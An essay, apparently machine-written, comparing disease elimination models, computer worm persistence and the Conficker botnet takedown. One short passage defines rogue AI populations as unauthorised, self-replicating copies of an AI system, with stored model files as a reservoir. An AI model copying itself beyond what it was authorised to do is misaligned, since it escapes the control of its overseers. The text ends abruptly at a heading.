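# Why contained replicators persist: Conficker, endemic disease and rogue AI

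## Containment, elimination and eradication: what the words mean

People often stop viruses, computer worms and other things that copy themselves from spreading, but they rarely get rid of them altogether. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers cut off the operators of Conficker, a worm behind one of the largest networks of hijacked computers ever seen, from most of the machines it had infected. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm in September 2014, when the records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) end. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed strategy documents published up to 2022 and found that an eradication campaign had reached its goal for only one human disease, smallpox.

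These two facts are puzzling only if we assume that a contained outbreak is dying out. Sometimes it is, but often it has settled at a lower level, is shrinking so slowly that the difference hardly matters, or has died down in one place while surviving in another. Everyday language has only one or two words for all these outcomes, so the terms need careful definition.

### Replicators, hosts and reproduction numbers

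A replicator is anything that uses hosts to make copies of itself, such as a virus, a computer worm, or an AI system that can set up further running copies of itself. A host is whatever the replicator needs to exist and copy itself: a person or an animal for a virus, a computer for a worm, and hardware able to run the model for an AI system. The term "host" comes from medicine, and in the *Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) it covers only people and other living organisms. Extending it to machines is convenient, but machines differ in how they recover. Most people with measles recover within weeks without help, while an infected computer generally stays infected until somebody cleans or replaces it.

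Whether an outbreak grows depends on the average number of new infections that each infected host causes. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is this average when every other host is susceptible. The effective reproduction number is the average under present conditions, with some hosts immune or out of reach. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, give the effective number as R₀ × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of the population that control measures protect.

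Take an infection with a basic number of 4. Ten cases lead to forty, and those forty to 160. If a vaccine protects half the population, each case still causes two more and the outbreak still grows, only less quickly. If it protects 80 per cent, the effective number is 0.8, so ten cases cause eight, those eight cause about six, and the outbreak shrinks. The dividing line is an effective number of 1, which this infection reaches once the vaccine protects three quarters of the population. (The formula assumes that immune and susceptible people mix evenly. They often don't, and clusters of unvaccinated people can keep an infection going when the average suggests that it should die out.)

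Getting the effective reproduction number below 1 guarantees decline, but the decline may be very slow if the number is only just below 1. Klepac and colleagues note that reaching elimination takes twice as long at 0.75 as at 0.5, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, it would take about ten times as long at 0.95 as at 0.5. The number also climbs again after a campaign has lowered it. While cases are rare, children are born who have never been exposed to the infection, and the supply of susceptible hosts builds up.

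### The ladder from control to extinction

Containment, in the broad sense, means stopping an outbreak's growth or its worst effects, whether or not the replicator disappears. Public health uses finer distinctions, and in March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradication, arranged the possible aims of a campaign in a hierarchy. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) contains the definitions that most of the field still refers to.

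| Rung | What it means | Must the effort go on? | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate effort brings the disease down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the illness in a defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No new infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to keep it from coming back | Measles |
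| Eradication | No new infections anywhere in the world, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

Elimination takes up two rungs because a country can eliminate a disease while the microbe that causes it remains. The Carter Center, an American charity that runs disease eradication programmes, gives neonatal tetanus as its example. The bacterium lives in the natural environment, so nobody can bring exposure to zero, but a country can reach the point where no newborn falls ill with it. Without a qualifier, "elimination" is best taken in the stricter sense of no new infections in one region.

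The step from elimination to eradication is the largest, because the work can stop only after eradication. A country that has eliminated measles must keep vaccinating as long as measles exists elsewhere. *How absolute is zero?*, in its history of malaria definitions, quotes the 1982 conference report that first officially separated the two ideas. That report described elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". Extinction is a further step, which no campaign has achieved. Smallpox is eradicated but not extinct under these definitions, because the virus still exists in laboratories.

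People use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Dowdle lists earlier writers who used "eradication" to mean the extinction of the pathogen, and others who used it to mean the end of transmission within a specified area, which would now count as elimination. In a report on the CDC's website, a conference working group proposed dropping the word "elimination" and speaking of degrees of control instead, but the proposal did not catch on. Khawar and colleagues found nine goals in use for 27 infectious conditions, and six of the nine amounted to control in the Dahlem sense.

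"Elimination as a public health problem" is probably the most misleading of these terms. It means that a disease has fallen below a numerical target, a level the Carter Center calls arbitrary in its definitions. For leprosy, the target was fewer than one case per 10,000 people. It was met worldwide in 2000, but the World Health Organization (WHO) is still trying to interrupt transmission by 2030. WHO's target for cervical cancer is fewer than four cases a year per 100,000 women in every country. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* points out that the virus that causes the cancer could still be circulating after every country had met that target.

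Loose wording like this does practical harm. Khawar and colleagues attribute the return of tuberculosis in rich countries in the 1990s to overconfident predictions, which led governments to cut public health spending while people were still passing on the infection.

### Worms, botnets, sinkholes and cleanup

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone having to open a file or click on a link. Conficker at first spread through a flaw in Windows. Each infected machine scanned the internet for others with the flaw and passed the worm to them. A later version also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. A patch, the manufacturer's repair for such a flaw, works a little like a vaccine because it closes one way in. It does not remove a worm already inside or protect against a weak password.

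People who write worms usually want to use the machines they infect. A botnet is a set of infected computers that receive commands from an operator, and each of these computers is called a bot, or zombie. Command and control is how the commands reach the bots, which can be through servers, internet domain names, or direct links between infected machines. Every Conficker bot computed a new list of domain names each day and tried to contact them. The operators could send new instructions by registering just one of those names, so the defenders had to block or take over all of them.

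The defenders mostly succeeded because researchers had worked out how the worm generated its list of domain names. This let them register or block the names in advance and direct the registered ones to their own servers, called sinkholes. Bots connect to a sinkhole as they would have connected to the operator, but they receive no orders, and the sinkhole logs each machine's internet address. Asghari and colleagues took their counts from almost six years of these logs.

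Cleanup is a separate job, in which somebody has to remove the malware from each infected computer by running a removal tool or reinstalling the system. Throwing away an infected computer also reduces the number of infected machines. A sinkhole leaves the malware in place. In Dowdle's hierarchy it is a form of control, though an unusual one, because it reduces the harm but may not reduce the number of infected hosts. Like other control measures, it works only as long as people maintain it. If the defenders stopped holding the domain names, the original operators could register one and reach the remaining bots again.

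This partly explains why there were still Conficker infections in 2014 despite the 2009 takedown, which did not remove the worm from infected machines.

### Three situations that people call "endemic"

A replicator that persists after its outbreak has passed is usually called "endemic". CDC's glossary defines the term as the constant presence of an agent in an area or population, or its usual prevalence there. Joi (2022), in *COVID-19 could become endemic*, writes that the term has no strict definition, but that epidemiologists generally mean an infection whose overall rates stay roughly constant. Public Health Ontario's *What Does it Mean for COVID-19 to be ‘Endemic’* (2021) reported no agreed definition for COVID-19 either, whether based on vaccination coverage or hospital admissions. An endemic disease is not necessarily mild. Epidemiologist Bill Hanage, quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan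 School of Public Health, cites tuberculosis as a reminder that endemic does not have to mean good.

Used this loosely, "endemic" covers at least three situations that have different causes.

At an **endemic equilibrium**, new infections balance recoveries and removals, so the infected population stays roughly level. *Mathematical analysis of fractional Chlamydia pandemic model* defines the term this way. The effective reproduction number averages 1 over time and returns to 1 after a disturbance. It drops when rising infections use up susceptible hosts, then rises again as infections fall and births or fading immunity replenish those hosts. With a basic reproduction number of 4, the simplest models reach equilibrium when about a quarter of the population is susceptible. An infection tends to die out by chance between outbreaks if the population is smaller than a threshold called the critical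 community size.

At an endemic equilibrium, the number of infections stays roughly level, often with waves. A one-off treatment drive lowers it, but it drifts back up because the conditions that set the level haven't changed. Getting rid of the infection requires lowering the effective reproduction number below 1 and keeping it there until no infections remain, usually by making hosts immune or cutting the contacts through which the infection spreads.

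A **decaying remnant** is an infected population that no longer replaces its losses but shrinks so slowly that it lasts for years. Conficker seems to have replaced its losses at first and then become a decaying remnant. Asghari and colleagues describe a plateau, when new infections and recoveries were in "dynamic equilibrium", followed by a decline at a roughly constant rate, with a median of 37 per cent a year across 62 countries. At that rate, a million infected machines would still number about ten thousand after a decade, and the last would disappear only after some thirty years.

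A decaying remnant declines in a long tail, which appears as a straight downward line on a logarithmic scale. Over a short period it is hard to tell from a plateau. At a decline of 37 per cent a year, the population falls by less than 4 per cent in a month, and an outage at the sinkhole could easily hide that. Since the population is already heading to zero, the choice is between waiting and speeding up removal. Cleanup is the right tool for speeding it up, although it has little lasting effect on a population at equilibrium. Protecting more uninfected hosts helps less, at least where new infections are few. Waiting is reasonable only if the remnant does no harm in the meantime and nobody can revive it.

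A **reservoir** is a place where a replicator survives out of reach and from which it can return, such as an animal species, a latent infection in a patient who seems well, or an old USB stick in a drawer. Yellow fever is the standard example. The campaign to eradicate it, which began in 1915, ran into trouble because the virus also lives in monkeys and other primates, which programmes for humans could not reach. Human cases can therefore stay at or near zero for years and then suddenly jump. A long quiet period is no reassurance, and it may make the next outbreak worse because susceptible hosts accumulate in the meantime.

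Neither mass vaccination of people nor treatment of patients removes a reservoir in monkeys. Someone has to act on the reservoir itself or guard against it indefinitely. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) treats a disease that passes between humans and another species as impossible or too difficult to eradicate. Dowdle, however, counts an independent reservoir as a serious disadvantage but not an absolute barrier if an effective intervention can target it. The experience with rabies supports Dowdle's view, at least regionally. Klepac and colleagues report that oral vaccination of foxes cleared fox rabies from western Europe, although a protective zone is still needed to stop it returning from neighbouring areas.

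Real cases can combine these conditions. Yellow fever in monkeys may be in equilibrium while also acting as a reservoir for people, and a decaying remnant of infected computers can start new outbreaks if somebody connects vulnerable machines to the same network. A count of infections therefore may not show which condition holds, and a wrong guess can do harm. Suppose a health ministry ends its vaccination programme after two years without a case. This saves money if the infection was a remnant that has now died out everywhere, but it makes another epidemic more likely if the infection survives in a reservoir.

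### Rogue AI populations

A rogue AI population is a set of running copies of an AI system that no person or organisation authorised, and that can maintain or increase their own number. Its hosts are the computers that run the copies. A copy of the model's files stored unused on a disk is not part of the population, but it could serve as a reservoir, since someone could start it up again.

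## What mathematical models say about when a replicator persists

Most epidemic models sort hosts into a few groups and track how quickly hosts move between them. The SIR model has three groups: susceptible hosts, which can catch the infection; infected hosts, which can pass it on; and removed hosts, which are immune or dead. If no hosts are born and immunity lasts for life, the model produces a single epidemic, which dies out because too few susceptible hosts remain to sustain it.

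David Earn, in a chapter of *Lecture Notes in Mathematical Epidemiology* (Brauer, van den Driessche and Wu, 2008), applies this version of the model to measles in New York City. With suitable starting numbers, it reproduces the 1962 epidemic fairly well. But New York had been having measles epidemics for decades, and no choice of numbers makes the model produce a second one, because it leaves out births.

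### The level at which births and infections balance

The model has an endemic equilibrium when births supply new susceptible hosts. Let s be the susceptible share of the population and i the infected share. An infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible. Infected people recover at a rate of γ per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Births and deaths both occur at a rate of μ per day, so the population stays constant. The equilibrium can be derived in four steps.

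1. New infections add βsi to the infected share each day, and recovery and death subtract (γ + μ)i. These balance when βs = γ + μ.
2. The basic reproduction number R₀ is β/(γ + μ), the infections caused per day multiplied by the average number of days infected. The balance in step 1 therefore requires s = 1/R₀.
3. Births add μ to the susceptible share each day, while deaths subtract μs and infections subtract βsi. These balance when μ(1 − s) = βsi.
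4. Putting γ + μ in place of βs, and 1/R₀ in place of the remaining s, gives **i = μ/(γ + μ) × (1 − 1/R₀)**.

The teaching notes *Including demography* give an equivalent formula for the number of people infected.

If measles has an R₀ of 15, an infection lasts 14 days and people live for 70 years, the fraction μ/(γ + μ) is roughly 14 days divided by 70 years, or 0.00055, and 1 − 1/R₀ is 14/15. Their product is about 0.0005, so about 0.05 per cent of people have measles at any one time. That is roughly 256 people in a city of 500,000 and 5 on an island of 10,000.

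A simple count confirms the figure. The city has about 20 births a day, and about 18 of those 20 children will eventually catch measles. Eighteen new cases a day, each lasting a fortnight, make about 250 at once. (The 14 days run from infection to recovery. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, allow 8 days before a patient becomes infectious and 5 days of infectiousness, so more than half of the 256 could not yet infect anyone.)

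Some control measures hardly change this level. If people in the city permanently halve their contacts, R₀ falls from 15 to 7.5, but the number infected drops only from 256 to about 237, because most children who escape measles this year catch it later. Vaccinating half of all newborns instead lowers the number to about 119, because it cuts the supply of susceptible hosts. The infection dies out once coverage passes 1 − 1/R₀, or 93 per cent when R₀ is 15. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* cites a target of 92 to 95 per cent, based on the same reasoning and an R₀ between 12 and 18, and warns that R₀ for measles varies widely from place to place.

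### When cleaned hosts can catch the infection again

Lasting immunity keeps the measles figure low. In the SIS model, hosts that recover become susceptible again immediately. This suits gonorrhoea, as well as computers whose owners remove a worm without fixing the flaw that let it in. Hethcote (1989), in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models*, proves that the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R₀ if R₀ is above 1, and falls to zero otherwise. With an R₀ of 2, the infected share settles at half of all hosts. With an R₀ of 15, it would be 93 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent in the measles calculation.

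A one-off cleanup drive does not change this level for long, but permanently doubling the speed of cleanup halves R₀, because each infected machine has half as long to infect others. If R₀ starts at 4, the first doubling cuts the infected share from 75 to 50 per cent and the second cuts it to zero. Hethcote also considers hosts that never recover and never leave the population. In that case there is no threshold, and any infection that can spread eventually reaches every host. Computers are closer to this case than people are, because they rarely recover unaided.

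### How chance ends a chain of infection

Both models treat the number of infected people as continuous, so it can fall to a hundredth of a person and then grow again. In reality the number is always whole, and once the last infected person recovers, the infection is gone from the population until somebody brings it in from elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows how much population size matters. Suppose each measles case infects one other person on average, with the number varying according to a Poisson distribution, and that a year holds 26 generations of cases. If the island starts the year with 5 cases, the chance that all five chains of infection end within the year is about 70 per cent. For a town of 100,000, which starts with about 51 cases, the chance that every chain ends is under 3 per cent. For the city, which starts with 256, it is less than one in ten million.

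Measles needs a larger population than this suggests. The British statistician M. S. Bartlett estimated in papers of 1957 and 1960 how large a city must be to sustain the infection without a break. *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966) summarises the results. Bartlett calculated that measles needed about 2,500 cases a year to persist, but records from British and American cities showed breaks wherever there were fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 reported cases a year. He concluded that measles would fade out in any city below a threshold of 250,000 to 300,000 people, known as the critical community size.

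The rough calculation gives too low a figure because it assumes a steady number of cases, while measles comes in waves. A large epidemic uses up susceptible children, and very few cases remain in the trough that follows. The simple SIR model with births also produces waves, but they die away as it approaches equilibrium, whereas those in New York continued from 1928 to 1964. Bartlett found that a little randomness was enough to keep the waves going, and the yearly gathering of children in schools has a similar effect. As Conlan and Grenfell explain, the virus can vanish in a trough even when the effective reproduction number is above 1. A population that averages 256 cases can therefore still lose the virus if the number falls to three every other summer.

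Black tested Bartlett's estimate on 19 islands, where infections from outside are less likely to hide a break in transmission. Between 1949 and 1964, measles disappeared at some point from every island with fewer than 500,000 people. Fiji, with 346,000, had cases in only 64 per cent of months. Hawaii, with 550,000, had cases in every month, though Black suspected that cases brought in by travellers had hidden some gaps. He also found that epidemics lasted longer where people lived further apart, because the virus took longer to run out of people to infect.

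Later models at first overestimated the threshold instead. *Disease extinction and community size* (Keeling and Grenfell, 1997) reports that the random models of the time required much larger populations for measles to persist than it needed in reality. Such models usually give every patient the same chance of recovering each day, so some recover almost at once and a few stay infectious for weeks, whereas real cases of measles last for similar lengths of time. Using a more realistic duration brought the model's critical population size much closer to the observed one.

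The critical community size also depends on the birth rate and on vaccination. In Conlan and Grenfell's simulations, a birth rate of 40 per thousand roughly halved it compared with a rate of 20, because more births refill the pool of susceptible children sooner. A rate of 30 raised it, because it produced large epidemics every second year with deeper troughs between them. Vaccination acts like a fall in the birth rate, so it can make chance extinction more likely well below 93 per cent coverage. For whooping cough in England and Wales, *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* puts the critical size at 150,000 to 250,000 people before vaccination and 800,000 to 1 million afterwards.

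An infection that spreads fast can still die out, because it leaves fewer hosts for later than a slower one does. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* cites a standard result that a single case starts an epidemic in a fully susceptible population with a probability of 1 − 1/R₀, which is 93 per cent for an R₀ of 15. But when measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846 and Fiji in 1875, it infected practically everyone within months. Conlan and Grenfell calculate that such an epidemic leaves too few susceptible people to sustain the virus, which then has to survive until enough children are born.

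### How linked populations reseed one another

Few towns are as isolated as the Faroes were. Guam is an exception in Black's own data. With only 63,000 people, it had measles in 80 per cent of months, while Tonga, with 57,000, had it in 12 per cent. Guam had a large transient military population and frequent flights to the mainland, and Black thought it too well connected to compare directly with the other islands.

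Keeling, Bjørnstad and Grenfell (2004), in *Metapopulation Dynamics of Infectious Diseases*, analyse how travel between populations affects how long an infection persists. If nobody travels between ten towns that are each too small to keep measles for long, the infection dies out in one after another and never returns. If people travel constantly, the towns' epidemics rise and fall together, and measles can die out in all of them at once when cases are low. With a moderate amount of travel, the epidemics fall out of step. While measles is absent from one town it is spreading in another, and a traveller carries it back once enough susceptible children have accumulated. In their simulations, the infection lasts longest at this moderate level of contact.

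Metcalf, Hampson and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, tried to measure this reseeding, which ecologists call a rescue effect. They compared 40 island countries with 138 others, allowing for the number of unvaccinated children, economic development and the share of migrants. The odds that a disease would disappear from a country's reports from one year to the next were about 1.5 times as high on islands for measles, and about twice as high for rubella and whooping cough. The estimate for mumps was more than ten times as high, but countries report mumps so poorly that it may be an artefact. Island status is a crude measure of isolation, since Britain and Singapore count as islands, so these figures probably understate the effect of real isolation.

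Metcalf and colleagues point out that concentrating a control campaign on big communities, and letting the infection fade in small ones that cannot sustain it, works only if the big communities keep the infection going. Before an outbreak in Wales, measles had persisted in Britain only by moving between communities, yet its persistence in the country as a whole looked robust. Cleaning one company's network at a time has the same problem if people carry infected laptops and USB sticks between companies.

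### Why early computer viruses stayed rare

In the SIS model, a virus either dies out or infects a large share of machines, unless its R₀ is barely above 1. A virus that settles at 1 per cent of machines needs an R₀ of about 1.01. This puzzled computer scientists because many real viruses survived for long periods on very few machines, and it would be odd if they all had an R₀ so close to 1.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply epidemic models to computer viruses. In 1991 they modelled a virus spreading over a directed random graph, a network in which each machine can infect only certain others, which may not be able to infect it back. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), they analysed virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused any real incident. Part of their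 explanation is that many viruses were below the epidemic threshold and so could not spread far.

They also found that successful viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, which they attributed to people exchanging software mostly within small circles. A virus soon infects most of a circle and then mostly reaches machines that already have it. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, also examine organisations that collect virus reports and respond centrally. If one report leads technicians to check the surrounding machines, each detection can remove several infections, which lowers R₀ for the whole organisation.

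This accounts well for the viruses that failed. It is less satisfying for those that stayed in circulation for years.

### Networks with a few very connected machines

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, used reports of 814 viruses in the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000 to calculate what share was still circulating a given time after first appearing. Many vanished within two months. After that, the share fell exponentially. Its characteristic lifetime (the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its earlier value) was roughly 14 months for viruses that infected boot sectors or documents and 6 to 9 months for those that infected program files. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report, so the lack of a remedy cannot explain these long lifetimes.

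Their explanation is that machines are unevenly connected. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. A hub's many links make it more likely to catch an infection and also give it more machines to infect, so its contribution to spread grows with the square of its number of links.

Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses a link divided by the rate at which machines are cured. If all machines have about the same number of links, the infection persists when λ exceeds 1 divided by that number. If the numbers differ, the threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. Suppose 99 per cent of machines have 2 links and 1 per cent have 200. The average is about 4, so the threshold would be about 0.25 if every machine had the average number of links. But the average of the squares is about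 404, so the threshold is actually about 0.01.

In an idealised scale-free network, the average squared number of links per machine grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold shrinks towards zero. Any infection can then persist, however weakly it spreads. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked this in simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines with an average of 6 links each. They also derived an approximate formula for the infected share, 2e^(−1/(3λ)). It gives about 1.2 per cent at a λ of 0.065, which is well below the 0.17 that an infection would need to persist in an even network with as many links. At 0.05 it gives about 0.25 per cent. Low prevalence is therefore normal over a wide range of spreading rates, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that every virus sits just above a threshold.

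Critics soon pointed out that real networks are finite. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with first showing that a finite scale-free network has a threshold above zero. But that threshold falls as the network grows. By the formula in *Immunization of complex networks*, the threshold for a network like the simulated ones is about 0.048 with a million machines and 0.032 with a billion. An infection with a λ of 0.04 would die out in the smaller network and persist in the larger. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes calculations for other scale-free networks, with more than 1,000 nodes, in which the threshold was at least ten times lower than in an even network.

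Lloyd also objected, eWeek reported, that the model lets a machine catch the same virus again after being cured. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* notes that the threshold for an outbreak has the same form when machines become permanently immune. But immunity leaves no steady level of infection, so the virus eventually runs out of hosts unless new ones arrive. The result about persistence therefore needs reinfection or a supply of new machines, and the internet of the 1990s had plenty of both.

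Knowing how many links each machine has is not enough to predict whether an infection will last, because the arrangement of those links also matters. *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) describes a network that has hubs but still has an epidemic threshold. The network is highly clustered, with long paths between distant parts, and its hubs tend to link to poorly connected machines.

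The practical advice is therefore to protect the hubs first. In the example with 2 and 200 links, immunising the 1 per cent of machines that are hubs raises the threshold about fiftyfold, to 0.5 or more, whereas immunising a random 1 per cent raises it by about 1 per cent. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) cites work in which immunising 20 per cent of the hubs in a growing scale-free network kept a virus from taking hold. But defenders have to know which machines are hubs, and an infection may spread through contacts that no one has mapped.

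The evidence that real viruses behaved this way is suggestive at best. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that email contacts, and even exchanges of floppy disks, had the same uneven pattern as the internet. The exponential decline in surviving viruses fits their model, but it would also appear if each virus had a constant chance of disappearing each month. The model is also of little use for understanding a worm that scans internet addresses, as Conficker did at first, because such a worm can reach machines that have no prior link to its host.

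### A long tail with no new infections

A replicator can persist without spreading. Suppose an operator has lost control of a million infected machines, and the malware has stopped copying itself. Owners of 90 per cent of the machines clean or replace them fast enough to halve the number of these infections each year. The other 10 per cent are neglected machines, such as an old computer running a shop display, and their number halves only every ten years.

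| Years later | Prompt owners' machines | Neglected machines | Total infected | Neglected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 450,000 | 93,300 | 543,300 | 17% |
| 5 | 28,100 | 70,700 | 98,800 | 72% |
| 10 | 900 | 50,000 | 50,900 | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 | over 99.9% |

After ten years about 5 per cent of the infections remain, and about 98 per cent of those are on neglected machines. The total falls by 46 per cent in the first year but only 8 per cent in the tenth. A projection based on the first year's rate of decline would give about 2,200 infections after ten years instead of 50,900.

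Each machine's chance of being cleaned is the same as it was at the start, but the machines that were easy to clean have gone, so the decline slows. An outside observer could mistake this for the cleanup losing momentum or the malware spreading again. The number of infected machines is still falling, and it was never at equilibrium.

Faster cleanup of the neglected machines would therefore help more than faster cleanup by the prompt owners. If the prompt owners cleaned up twice as fast, the total after ten years would fall from 50,900 to 50,000, whereas cutting the neglected machines' half-life from ten years to five would reduce it to 25,900. A campaign that sends every owner the same warning will probably get most of its response from people who would have dealt with the problem soon anyway.

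### What a curve of infections cannot settle

These calculations all assume fixed rates, but real rates change. Vaccination campaigns lapse, birth rates fall, and manufacturers stop issuing patches. At a constant half-life of ten years, the last neglected machine in the example would lose its infection after about 166 years, but the computer is unlikely to run that long. Models can also leave out the most important factor. Earn notes that the simple SIR model cannot explain why plague repeatedly disappeared from London and returned, probably because the model omits rats.

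Even with steady rates, different processes can produce the same curve. Asghari and colleagues found a median decline of 37 per cent a year for Conficker. A decline of that size could mean that owners clean 37 per cent of infected machines each year and no new infections occur, or that they clean 60 per cent a year while each infected machine infects an average of 0.5 others before it is cleaned. Completely protecting uninfected machines would have no effect in the first case, but would raise the annual decline to 60 per cent in the second.

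Researchers can sometimes separate rival explanations by looking at what happens when conditions change. In the whooping cough study, the model's critical community size before vaccination rose gradually with the length of immunity. Very brief immunity put it slightly below the range seen in the data and permanent immunity slightly above, so the lengths in between were hard to tell apart. The predictions differed more once vaccination began, and the later data favoured immunity that is long-lasting but not lifelong. In *Determinants of measles persistence in Beijing, China*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered several possible reasons why measles continued despite high vaccination coverage, including migration, early loss of maternal immunity in babies, and more contact among infants. They fitted models to cases from 2005 to 2014 and then checked the predictions against cases from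 2015 to 2019, which is a harder test than matching the data used for fitting.

Hethcote thought models were more reliable for comparing control measures than for predicting numbers, because the ranking of the measures often stays the same under many different assumptions. For a slowly shrinking botnet, however, even the ranking depends on whether the worm is still infecting machines. A sinkhole's count of infected machines does not show whether it is, because the count treats a machine infected yesterday the same as one infected for five years.

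## The Conficker record: control cut in 2009, infections for years after

Evidence of whether Conficker was still spreading goes beyond the sinkhole's counts. Researchers analyzed the worm's code within weeks, and the defenders later described what they had done. One version of the worm could not spread by itself, so its counts give a rough estimate of how fast infections disappeared when no new ones replaced them.

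### A flaw that already had a patch

Microsoft released the patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The flaw, usually known by its bulletin number, MS08-067, was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could make a computer run a program by sending it one specially written request, and on several versions of Windows this didn't require a password. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for and that draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

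The first version, Conficker A, picked internet addresses at random and tried to exploit the flaw at each one. SRI International, an American research institute, monitors a block of addresses to detect such scans. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed it, only slightly more than the usual background from older worms. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran report in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that the worm did this despite a bug in its random number generator that left more than three quarters of all internet addresses unscanned.

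Version B followed on 29 December with two more ways to spread, neither of which the patch blocked. It tried more than 240 common passwords on other computers in the same network, and it copied itself to USB sticks. When somebody plugged in an infected stick, Windows offered an option labelled "Open folder to view files", but choosing it ran the worm.

The new routes also undid cleanup. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer put the worm back when they plugged the stick in again, and according to the Rendon Group, a company could reinfect its whole network this way. The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked the websites of security companies, so an infected machine could no longer get fixes automatically.

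Some organisations had decided against automatic patching. Porras and colleagues mention an outbreak at a Sheffield hospital as a sign that even careful organisations may accept some exposure to keep their systems undisturbed. They also noticed that infections were densest in regions where pirated copies of Windows were common and people rarely installed patches.

### Registering the names before the operators could

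Versions A and B each generated their own list of 250 domain names a day. A bot that reached a server under one of these names asked for a file, but ran it only if it was digitally signed with the operators' private key. The signature check stopped rivals from taking over the botnet by registering a name. It also stopped the defenders from sending the bots a program to delete the worm, as police later did with some other botnets, so the defenders could only occupy the names.

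The security company FireEye had already tried this on a smaller scale in late 2008, when it registered domain names before the operators of the spam botnet Srizbi could. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

Conficker's opponents therefore needed the names to be free, or nearly so. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, agreed to waive its fees, and most registrars charged nothing. Version A generated names only under .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, which three companies managed. Version B added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the .cn names within days of a request. When the companies and researchers announced their partnership on 12 February 2009, they had registered every Conficker name for the next ten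 days. They became known as the Conficker Working Group.

The operators responded within weeks. Variant C, which researchers identified around the start of March, generated 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, and each bot tried 500 of them. About 1 per cent of the bots would try any given name that day, but if the operators registered 100 names, about 63 per cent would try at least one. The defenders had to block all 50,000 every day, and more than 100 of the endings belonged to individual countries, each with its own registry and laws. Variant C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another without using domain names.

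To install variant C on existing bots, the operators first had to reach them through the old list. Some machines upgraded on 5 March. More upgraded on 10 and 17 March, when the group failed to register some of the names. The Rendon Group's history counts two missed names in one place and three in another, and puts the number of machines that moved to variant C at nearly a million. Versions A and B together generated about 16,500 names between the group's announcement and 17 March, so missing roughly one in six thousand was enough to let the operators reach the bots.

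Variant C began using its longer list of domain names on 1 April. Newspapers and television had predicted trouble for that day, but the group had blocked the names and nothing happened. About a week later, the operators used the peer-to-peer links between infected machines, which the group did not control, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software that cost between $50 and $100. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the software.

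That was the last update recorded in the Rendon Group's history. Nearly everyone interviewed for it thought the Conficker Working Group had kept the operators from using the botnet for a major attack. Some thought a determined operator would eventually have found another mistake to exploit. The operators may have given up because of the publicity, or because they had made their money, so the working group's efforts probably explain only part of their later inactivity.

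### Cleanup as the group's main failure

The same people judged the cleanup of infected machines much more harshly. Those who mentioned it as a goal called the result an "absolute failure", a "complete failure" or "barely even touched". A year after the worm first appeared, versions A and B were still on an estimated five to thirteen million computers.

In February 2009, one interviewee recalled, the group believed that patching would solve the problem, so it only had to hold off the operators until Microsoft and the antivirus companies reached their customers. Cleanup was not central to this plan. Microsoft had updated its removal tool on 11 January, but the tool mostly reached people who kept their computers up to date, who were the least likely to have caught the worm.

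The members disagreed afterwards about whether they could have done better. One wished they had contacted internet service providers (ISPs) systematically from the start. Another thought the group should never have taken on the job, because it was impossible. A third noted that some firms earn a living by cleaning up for particular ISPs, but nobody pays for cleaning up the internet as a whole.

Meanwhile the domain names still needed blocking, and there was no agreed date for stopping. Some national registries withdrew from the effort against variant C. When the group's members were asked what they would have told themselves a year earlier, their most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Several also described burnout among the volunteers.

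### The variant that could not spread

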